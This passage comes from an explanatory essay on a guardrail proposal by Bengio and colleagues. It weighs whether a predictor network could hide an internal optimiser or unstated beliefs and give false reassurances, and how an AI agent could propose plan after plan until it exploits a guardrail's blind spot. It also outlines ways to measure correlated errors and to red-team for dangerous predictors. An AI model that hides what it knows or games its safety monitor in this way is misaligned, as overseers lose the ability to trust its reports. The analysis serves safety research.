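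Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause makes no difference to the theorem. A network with an internal optimiser counts as dangerous if it would do enough harm, and the loss penalises its false reassurances like any other error. They also expect such an optimiser to be hard to hide, because either its goal would appear in the explanations the system has to give, or the answers would deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way. They concede that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in its statements. Getting a model to report all the information it encodes is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (the "ELK" in Bengio's title), and they claim only a partial solution.

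The reply is correct about the theorem, but it weakens the case for a small R_shell. Once a single cause can produce every error, the number of errors no longer measures how rare the pattern is. The case then depends mostly on the absence of any reward for outcomes.

A defender of the approach in the forum discussion makes that case without any counting. The defender argues that a dangerous agent becomes more likely as training rewards outcomes more, measures them over a longer period, and links the system and the world through tighter feedback. A system trained for years on a company's share price is at one extreme. A predictor scored directly on its answers is at the other, because training does not select its answers for what they cause. The defender grants that training such a predictor might still produce an agent by accident, since nobody understands the process well enough to rule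 that out. The critic agrees that there is a spectrum and finds the direction promising, but expects agents to emerge more easily. This is a disagreement about C_bad, on which neither has data.

The critic also argues that a predictor without a goal can behave as if it had one, because any mistake in its model of the world can have the same effect as a persistent goal. Several models may also fit the data equally well and give different but consistent answers, which would allow a choice among them that nobody could monitor.

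Suppose a network has wrongly learned that one laboratory's procedures are always safe. It will approve every step of a plan that uses that laboratory, for as long as it runs. If the posterior contains the same mistake, the network's deviation from it is zero, and the theorem doesn't apply because it measures safety relative to the posterior. If the data don't settle whether the procedures are safe, a network that treats them as certainly safe deviates from the posterior, and the theorem covers this as another case in which one cause produces many errors.

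A mistake in the network's estimates doesn't adapt as a goal would, so a plan that benefits from the mistake would lose that benefit if it moved to another laboratory. But an AI agent can adapt its plans to the mistake. If it proposes plan after plan, it will eventually find the laboratory about which the guardrail is wrong.

### What measurements could add

Developers can check directly whether errors are independent. They need several networks to do this, because the 1% and the correlation in the example describe how often errors occur together across networks, and neither can be measured from how errors cluster within a single network. They would train perhaps twenty small predictors to similar losses and ask each the same 10,000 safety-relevant questions. They would rescale the deviations on each question to have a standard deviation of 1 across networks, then average each network's rescaled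 deviations across the questions.

The standard deviation of these averages across networks is √(ρ + (1−ρ)/10,000), where ρ is now the average correlation. It is 0.01 if the errors are independent, 0.10 if ρ is 0.01, and 0.71 if ρ is 0.5. Twenty networks are enough to distinguish these three cases. A high standard deviation would rule out a probability anywhere near 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A low one would be encouraging but couldn't exclude the possibility that one network in a million approves everything, since that would add only about 0.0001 to the correlation.

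For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing networks with the same loss and checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict which networks are dangerous. Real danger is too rare to study this way, so developers would need a substitute measure, such as the number of false reassurances on a practice plan. If the predictions were accurate, training could concentrate on dangerous networks by accident. Inaccurate predictions would support the assumption, at least for the substitute and features tested.

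The paper also proposes a test that could refute the claim that R_shell is small. Developers would run many independent initialisations and training runs to see which losses occur, then use red-teaming or automated search to look for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end up. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would count against the claim.

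A search that optimises for danger shows only that dangerous networks exist, which is consistent with the theorem. If ordinary training runs produce many of them, the product of the two factors must be large, but either factor could be responsible. To isolate R_shell, developers need samples from the band that weren't selected by training. Bengio and colleagues mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step so that the network moves among low-loss solutions. In theory it visits them in known proportions, but in a large network it may never reach most of them.

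A search can refute a small R_shell but can't certify one by itself. Certification would take a structural argument, such as the geometric one, or a sampling method of established accuracy. Direct counting is impractical: 59 flawless training runs were enough to bound the failure rate at 5%, but a bound of one in a million would take about three million.
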